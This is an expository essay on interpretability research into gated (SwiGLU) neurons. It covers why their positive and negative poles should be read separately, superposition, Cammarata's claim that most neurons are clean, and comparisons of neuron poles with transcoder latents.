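A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain why the SwiGLU neurons in models such as Llama are different. A SwiGLU neuron computes two values from its input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a=\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\qquad u=w_{\text{in}}\cdot x,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

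Swish is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. The first value therefore works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second value determines the sign of the activation, which can be large in either direction. For a neuron with $w_{\text{gate}}=(1,0)$ and $w_{\text{in}}=(0,1)$:

| Input | Gate $g$ | Second signal $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
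| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |

The inputs that produce the two strong activations are perpendicular, and reversing the first input produces almost no activation. In a signed SAE latent, by contrast, reversing the input (measured from the offset) reverses the coefficient. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive the general rule for strong activations. The positive pole responds to the direction $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}}$ and the negative pole to $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}}$. These directions are perpendicular whenever the two weight vectors have the same length.

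The poles have exactly opposite effects on the output, since one adds $v_i$ and the other subtracts it. A gated neuron can therefore promote some tokens in one kind of context and suppress the same tokens in an unrelated one. This is a good reason to describe the poles separately, as Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend.

Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The choice of positive pole is therefore arbitrary, as it is for a PCA atom, and examining only the highest activations may miss the more important pole.

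The model depends heavily on sign, even for small values. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers reversed the sign of the activation function's negative outputs in 2% of neurons, chosen for their unusual distributions of values. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing the signs did more damage than setting the same neurons' positive values to zero. Because Swish can't produce large negative numbers, a reader who ignores weak activations may miss something the model needs.

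### Two features in one number

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how a network could use the two signs to store more features than it has dimensions. Their small network compresses a list of non-negative features $x$ into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Suppose there are two features but $h$ is a single number. With $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$, the hidden value is $h=x_1-x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then $h=0.8$ and the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If only the second is present, then $h=-0.8$ and the output is (0, 0.8), also correct. If both are present at 0.8, they cancel, so $h=0$ and the network outputs (0, 0).

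This works well when the features are rare. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, with a value uniform between 0 and 1. Errors occur only when both are present, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of $p/3$. At $p=0.05$, the opposite pair has one twentieth of that error. Without the ReLU, a first feature of 0.8 on its own would produce the output (0.8, −0.8), and the average error would be $2p/3$, twice the error from ignoring one feature.

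Each pole of the hidden number has exactly one meaning, although the number as a whole has two unrelated ones. Reading poles separately should therefore work well for networks that store features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues also found other arrangements, including five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, where activating "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". Two neurons have only four poles, and if one corner of the pentagon lies on an axis, every pole responds to at least two features, so separating the signs isn't enough.

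*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a compatible result. If the data come from sparse underlying variables and activations can't be negative, the best code gives those variables their own neurons, unless there are too few neurons, in which case it spreads the variables over many of them. Because the proof assumes both sparsity and non-negativity, it doesn't show that non-negativity alone has this effect.

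### The claim that most poles have one job

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that networks hardly use superposition in this sense. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B produced these estimates:

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
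|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata warns that the shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the reader includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations came just before the word "boat" but seemed unrelated because the analysis tool only used earlier text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%.

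Neurons seemed far less interpretable in 2023. Cammarata recalls that an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and that the median neuron in an Anthropic study scored 0 out of 14. Separating the signs can't explain much of the improvement since then, because nearly all the strong activations in both models were already positive. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, whose neurons never go below about −0.17, and Anthropic's small model used ReLU. Newer models, better tools and a broader idea of what counts as one job must account for most of the change.

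The idea of one job is broad because Cammarata expects neurons to grow offshoots during training, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata's history of the neuron explains how the two are connected, but a short description still has to mention both.

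The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Nick Cammarata's essay, describes a new interpretation in which the neuron activates positively for V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes and the spray from fireboats, and negatively for round objects.

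This example doesn't favor a non-negative code. Cats and cars were both at the positive end, so splitting the neuron by sign wouldn't have separated them. Looking at both ends together helped Cammarata recognize the contrast between pointed and round, but later layers never receive the negative values because InceptionV1 uses ReLU.

To test what happens when neurons run short, Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles. This counts against the view that a shortage of neurons always produces mixtures of unrelated features. However, in the toy model, sharing neurons helps mainly when features rarely occur together, so the same test on rare concepts in a language model would be more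 informative than one on curves.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay as a whole. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata conceded that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. These objections concern how much follows from readable neurons, and they do not test the 90% figure.

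### No score for whole neurons

Crediting non-negativity would require the same audit on the same neurons with both signs read together, and nobody seems to have published one. If 90% of poles have one main job, which is Cammarata's figure, then at least 80% of neurons have one main job on each pole, though the two jobs may be unrelated.

In the blinded audit of signed SAE latents, the positive and negative sides were unrelated in 64% of cases. If the same were true of neurons, at most 36% would have a single role when read whole, far below 90%, and splitting by sign would be very useful. But some neurons act almost entirely through one sign, and splitting these makes little difference. The value of splitting therefore depends on how many neurons use both signs strongly, which is not yet known.

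Even a large gap could partly reflect the split itself, because splitting the examples in two leaves less for each description to cover. A researcher could control for this by also splitting each neuron's examples into two groups by similarity, ignoring sign. If the groups formed by sign were just as coherent, that would be good evidence that sign is a natural boundary.

### How few activations matter

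In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

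They found that neurons have most of their effect at the two extremes of their activations, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. This treats positive and negative values alike and amounts to reading each pole where it is strongest. They traced what activates each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped its activity into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

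AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and distinguished such passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A language model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that could be recovered.
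- Agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these, because random text is an easy contrast for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also included random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis. These baselines can show whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, but measuring the effect of sign requires comparing whole neurons with their poles.

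testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests testing patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Dorrell's test on an SAE for GPT-2 is a reason to take this seriously, since the violations there appeared only on unfamiliar kinds of text.

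A second reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured sparsity more widely, in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (without experts) and six were mixtures of experts. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives totals over all layers for the dense models.

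| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rises. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Even with each active neuron assigned to a single pole, a person would have to interpret far more neurons than the few dozen active latents of a typical SAE. This comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because an SAE reconstruction may raise the loss by more than 2.9%.

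The model that Tigges and colleagues used looks less sparse once the shared expert, which is active on every token, is included. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with k-means instead of the router produced almost the same selectivity. Sorting the inputs can therefore make a neuron look more selective without any change to its signs. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% claim.

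### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron works by subtracting its output vector. Reading the vector in its positive direction would therefore give the wrong idea of what the neuron does. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, although both contexts make sense once we know that the neuron promotes "John".

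Only one pole of a neuron can be active on any token, so the measurement in effect treats each sign separately. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show how the meanings of the two poles relate, and a neuron could still have different meanings on different tokens.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact. This partly answers the worry about combinations of neurons, since a group can be interpretable when the individual neurons in it are interpretable.

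In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in place of trained tools, selecting the neurons by what activated them and what they contributed. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Useful directions evidently exist in the model before anyone trains a sparse, non-negative code, though these results don't show that most neurons are equally useful.

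### Learned features that match a pole

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared poles directly with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a sparse, non-negative code to predict an MLP block's output from its input. They searched 13 open-source transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched one pole.

In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two thirds of the way through the model, such latents made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. Matches were much rarer in early layers. A matched neuron typically had two latents, one for each sign. A standard transcoder can't avoid this split, because one non-negative latent can't both add and subtract a vector. A single signed latent wouldn't easily replace both either, because the latents for the two signs respond to different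 input directions.

Poles also help explain which latents reappear when the random seed changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on a 10,240-neuron layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 256,000 latents, 20,400 had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million latents, only 22,000 matched between runs, close to the layer's total of 20,480 poles. The neurons seem to provide fixed axes that a sparse, non-negative objective often fails to provide by itself. But part of the instability is an artifact of training, because many of the other latents in these TopK transcoders had stayed close to their random starting directions.

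One test of readability measured how well a language model could match examples to the right unit. On the strongest activations, separate poles did about as well as transcoder latents. When the examples came from the full range of activations, poles did noticeably worse, even though each pole's values are non-negative. Restricting attention to strong activations therefore matters for readability even after the signs are separated.

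Poles were also worse than transcoder latents at capturing very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found the unit that best predicted each. The example that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. A model has a limited number of neurons, while a wide dictionary can include latents for phrases that no single neuron represents.

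Separating a neuron's signs sometimes left unrelated meanings on the same pole. Gemma 3 4B used three such polysemantic neurons when it translated the Russian word for "red", so transcoder latents had to combine two to four neurons into a cleaner feature for the color.
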